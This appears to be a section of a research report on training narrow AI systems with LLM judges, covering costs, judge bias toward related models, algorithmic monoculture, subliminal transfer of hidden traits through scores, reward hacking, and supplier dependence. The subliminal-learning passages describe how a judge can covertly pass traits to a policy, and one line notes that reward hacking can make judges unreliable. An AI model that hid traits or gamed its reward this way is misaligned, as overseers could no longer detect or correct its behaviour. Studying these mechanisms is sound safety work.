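OpenAI Deep Research costs about $1.80 per ScholarQA question, and DR Tulu costs about $0.0019. Training DR Tulu took roughly 27,000 GPU hours, or about $54,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, so the savings over OpenAI Deep Research would cover the training after about 30,000 reports. Salaries, judge calls and GPT-5's examples would add to the training cost, and each extra $10,000 would raise the break-even point by about 5,600 reports.

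The break-even point depends heavily on which general model the buyer would otherwise use. If that model could write an equally good report for ten cents, DR Tulu would have to write about 550,000 reports to break even. A university department that wants 100 reports a week should not train its own system at either price, but a company with a million users might recover the cost within days. The department can still use DR Tulu without paying for training, because Shao and colleagues released the model publicly.

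Smaller projects cost much less. Training a 14-billion-parameter research agent to beat Claude Sonnet 4 costs about $350, according to *open deep research*, a tutorial from OpenPipe, which makes training software. Staff time can easily cost more than that. Corbitt's *How to Train Your Agent* describes an OpenPipe system that answers questions by searching a user's email. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3, and training it took about $80 of GPU time and a week of engineering.

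If the engineer's week costs $4,000, as assumed earlier for a narrow system, the total is $4,080. A thousand searches cost $55 with o3 and $8 with the smaller o4-mini. Even if the trained model cost nothing to run, it would need about 74,000 searches to pay for itself against o3 and 510,000 against o4-mini. Corbitt's talk covers rewards that a program can verify, so his figures are evidence about running costs, not about AI judges.

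The clinic would probably lose money on its own policy. The labels, task description and checks by nurses cost about $3,000. If a general model costs two cents per draft and the clinic's policy costs nothing to run, the clinic would break even after 150,000 drafts, or about 12 years at 50 questions per working day. A hundred clinics sharing the same system would break even in six weeks.

Small models can have advantages besides lower cost. Salesforce runs a small classifier on every request its customer-service agents receive, and says it takes about 50 milliseconds, compared with roughly a second for a general model. Oumi's *Building Customer Support with a sub-1B Small Language Model that Beats GPT-5.4* describes a support-ticket classifier that runs on a laptop, and claims it is 6.3 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.4. These are companies' claims about their own products, and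 they aren't evidence about training with an AI judge. A clinic might value a model that runs on its own laptop because it can answer patients without sending their questions to another company.

Privacy during training is a separate problem, because a supplier that hosts the judge receives the training questions and every draft the judge scores. The clinic would have to remove identifying details, train on invented questions, or run the judge on its own hardware.

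### How long a lead over general models lasts

A narrow system that outperforms current general models may not outperform later ones. *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (August 2025) concludes that specialised models now consistently outperform general ones in fields including healthcare, finance and law. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found the opposite on questions about real scientific experiments, where 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. This comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in the models' size and training.

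In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.8 percentage points on average. Its training used about 20,000 verified facts and the links between them, and the test questions required chains of three to five such links. But Gemini had no special preparation for these questions, and according to the paper, similar training would probably improve a large model too.

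Training on a single task may produce a larger advantage than training on a whole field. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately for each of 12 machine-learning tasks, such as building a program that grades essays. On eight of them, it achieved better results than large general models that worked from prompts. Each task took one to three days on eight GPUs, or about $400 to $1,150 at $2 per GPU hour, so a hundred tasks would cost $38,000 to $115,000 in computing alone. These tasks are scored automatically, so the critic's argument doesn't apply to them. The large models' results came from earlier runs, and newer models might do better.

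None of these studies followed a single trained policy as new general models appeared, so they give no estimate of how long a lead lasts. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, predicts that general models will keep reducing the benefit of building a language model from a field's own texts. It recommends fine-tuning the latest general model for the task.

That advice allows for narrow systems if their developers are willing to retrain them. The clinic could keep its rubric and most of its gold set, replace the underlying open model every year or two, and train again. It would have to break even before the next replacement, which it could not do at 12,500 drafts a year, but the hundred clinics would have ample time.

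### One judge behind many systems

The safety complaint is that a judge can pass its faults to the policies it trains. A fault matters more if many systems share it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises earlier warnings about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions use the same model and so all make the same errors.

Suppose each judge has a 5% chance of overrating reassurance, and every policy trained with such a judge learns to reassure patients too readily. If 100 clinics use judges whose faults are independent, about five clinics will be affected, and almost never more than 15. If they all use the same judge, there is a 95% chance that none is affected and a 5% chance that all 100 are. The expected number is five either way, but if a shared judge has the fault, there is no unaffected system left for comparison.

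Real cases would be less extreme. Policies produce different outputs during training, so the same judge won't necessarily lead them all to the same mistake. Systems for different tasks also share fewer errors. A judge's error about ibuprofen would harm the clinic's system but not one that drafts tenancy letters, whereas a bias toward long answers could affect both.

Choosing judges from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities increase. The strongest judges may therefore be poor at catching one another's mistakes.

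A single general agent working in all 100 clinics would also repeat its errors everywhere, so the shared judge doesn't make narrow systems worse than the alternative. But it does weaken one advantage Drexler claimed for them, that people could compare independent systems and use some to check others.

### Judges that favour related models

Judges also tend to favour models related to themselves. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models separately on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the resulting versions against each other.

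Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much judge models favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it in relative terms. The researchers average this excess over both judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral-7B students and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B students, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. In further tests, favouritism was strongest for the smallest students, possibly because they learn a teacher's formatting and style more readily than its substance.

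This bias therefore inflates test results most for small task-trained models. A clinic that trained a model on GPT-4o's replies and then used GPT-4o to judge whether the model was ready could get too favourable an assessment.

Rubrics do little to prevent the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions. They favoured answers from related models by 1.22 places with five explicit criteria and by 1.26 places without any. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges gave related models undeserved credit when checking criteria, though the effect varied. On health questions, two Llama judges were harder on related models than on others.

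A judge's bias toward related models probably affects training less than testing. If the judge gives every draft the same bonus because the policy is related to the judge, the bonus cancels out when GRPO compares each draft with the group's average.

A bonus that varies between drafts does not cancel out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that 61% of the family favouritism in its most controlled comparison disappeared after accounting for how likely the judge was to write the text itself. If judges reward familiar wording, training could gradually pull the clinic's policy towards the judge's style. This would be harmless if the policy only picked up the judge's punctuation, but not if it picked up a habit of playing down risks.

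*CoEval* (2026), a method for comparing models, avoids the problem by never letting a judge score a candidate from the same vendor. The clinic could apply a similar rule to its final test, and also exclude judges from any vendor whose models wrote its training examples or judged its rollouts. Using the nurses' own comparisons instead would be safer still.

### Traits that pass through labels and scores

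Unlike ordinary biases, which leave signs in the text such as longer drafts, *subliminal learning* leaves none that a reader could recognise. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. In their experiments, a teacher model with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on the lists came to prefer the same animal. A narrow system trained with a judge might pick up the judge's traits in a similar way, even when the judge supplies only labels or scores and writes nothing that the policy reads.

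In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, write five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas. The researchers measured how much this instruction increased the probability the judge assigned to each list. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs.

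The student's preference for the judge's animal rose compared with a control, and fell when the researchers swapped the labels. The effect was clearest for cats and lions and weakest for pandas, and in some cases a second round of training strengthened it. But choosing pairs this way isolates the hidden preference, which makes transfer easier. An ordinary judge would give a single overall verdict that combined a preference for cats with all its other preferences.

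*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed that artificial step and used GRPO. Two small student models, with about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's own base model with a favourite animal, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the list. Each student had a twin trained by a judge with a different favourite animal, so any difference between the twins' preferences would be due to the judges.

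A single training step changes the student's preference for, say, elephants by roughly

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

where *η* is the size of the step, *A* is the advantage of list *i*, and *k* measures how far making that list more likely also moves the student towards elephants. The trait passes on only if the judge's hidden preference raises the scores of lists with a positive *k*. Judges did this by accident. In invented words they favoured letters from their animal's name, and in number lists they favoured larger or smaller numbers.

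Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because too few lists followed the rules. Transfer passed their main statistical test in 17 of the other 46. The transfer disappeared in two follow-up experiments when both twins received the average of the two judges' scores, which confirms that the difference between the judges caused it.

The effects were small. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically changed by about 7%, and the animal that students named in their answers shifted in only two combinations. Judges that preferred rude or harsh answers also influenced their students, but changed the choices implied by the students' probabilities by no more than about one percentage point. Some of the transfer went against the judge's preference.

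The type of judge made a large difference. None of the 46 combinations passed the test when the judge came from the other student's model family. With larger judges, none of 16 combinations passed, even when the judge came from the student's own family. These judges' scores still contained the hidden preference, but on different lists from the ones that would have changed the student's behavior. The tests could have missed a small effect, and nobody has yet tested large policies.

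Labels and rewards can therefore transmit hidden traits, at least in small models under artificial conditions. Both experiments derived the reward from a judge's probabilities, whereas the clinic's judge would check drafts against a rubric. Training a small Qwen policy with a large judge from another company is also very different from the conditions in which transfer occurred. Visible biases, such as a preference for reassurance, are a much better-documented danger.

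### What people can inspect

A defender of narrow systems can reply that a judge's faults are easier to contain than an agent's. The judge only returns scores and does not write to patients or operate the clinic's computers, so its faults can cause harm only through what the policy learns. The policy can only draft replies, which a nurse reads before sending. Even if the judge could write software or run a persuasion campaign, rewarding drafts about ibuprofen does not obviously give the policy those abilities.

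The clinic can also keep the same version of the judge and test it before training. Kim and Choi suggest measuring whether a judge's scores contain a named trait, such as harshness, and whether those scores would push the specific policy being trained towards it. The test finds only traits that someone thinks to name. A single audit also isn't enough, because reward hacking can make even an unchanged judge unreliable later in training.

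People can read a rubric and change it before training begins. A nurse who finds "reassures the patient" in the list can delete it, which she can't do with a preference stored in a model's parameters. But to see how loosely a judge will apply the rubric, she has to look at the judge's verdicts on actual drafts.

The safety complaint is strongest when nobody makes these checks, or when the task is too hard for people to tell whether the judge was right. For the clinic's drafts, nurses can test the trained model directly, whatever the source of its reward. These tests protect most of what the clinic wanted from a narrow system, if they include the rare and dangerous questions.

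### Depending on a supplier

Using another company's judge also creates commercial risks. A price increase affects only new training, since the finished policy runs without the judge. Losing access halfway through a training run is worse, because capable judges have consistently different preferences, and a replacement would reward somewhat different drafts. The clinic could test the new judge on its gold set for a few dollars, but nurses would also have to read new drafts from the policy, at about $150 for 50 drafts.

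Suppliers also restrict what customers may do with a model's outputs. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert writes that the terms for hosted models have long barred distillation for "competitive purposes". Academics and open-model developers in the United States used to worry about these terms, but the worry faded in 2024, and he knows of no action against smaller developers. A clinic's drafting system hardly competes with a general assistant, but a company selling such systems to hundreds of clinics would have more reason to read the terms closely.

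Lambert was responding to Anthropic's statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and said some of these were rubric-based grading tasks in which Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

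Lambert thought DeepSeek's use was too small to matter much to its next model. He acknowledged that the rubric tasks could have supplied rewards during a live training run, but called this "extremely unlikely" because the access was spread over so many accounts. The volume of use supports his view, since even if all 150,000 exchanges had been verdicts, they would be less than a tenth of the 1.6 million that a large rubric run needs.

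They would, however, have been enough to train a separate judge. How2Judge was trained on GPT-5's verdicts on 73,000 outputs, and Xie and colleagues' probes on fewer than 4,000 verdicts. Anthropic's statement does not show that DeepSeek did this. But because a judge can be trained on so few verdicts, a supplier might care about even a modest amount of grading, and terms that forbid training on outputs could affect a developer who labels a single batch as well as one who calls the judge continually.

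Open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download, remove most of these risks. A supplier cannot retire a copy the clinic already has or raise its price, although the licence may limit its use. In DR Tulu's experiment, the policy scored 1.3 points lower with the open judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-OSS-120B gave less false credit than the hosted GPT-4o-mini. Xie and colleagues found that a small open judge also cuts judging time sharply, though the whole run speeds up by less because the policy still has to generate its rollouts.

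Using an open judge for independence can bring back the risk of hidden traits passing through scores. The cheapest open judge is often the model that the policy started from, as in DR Tulu's experiment and *ACE-RL*, and Kim and Choi detected such traits in a similar setup. A developer who wants independence without this risk should choose an open judge from another family.

Open weights don't help someone who wants nobody to build capable general models. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B exist because Alibaba and OpenAI trained them, and a better open judge will exist only if some company trains a better general model and releases it. A clinic that uses an open judge can stop paying a supplier, but it still depends on companies to train and release general models.
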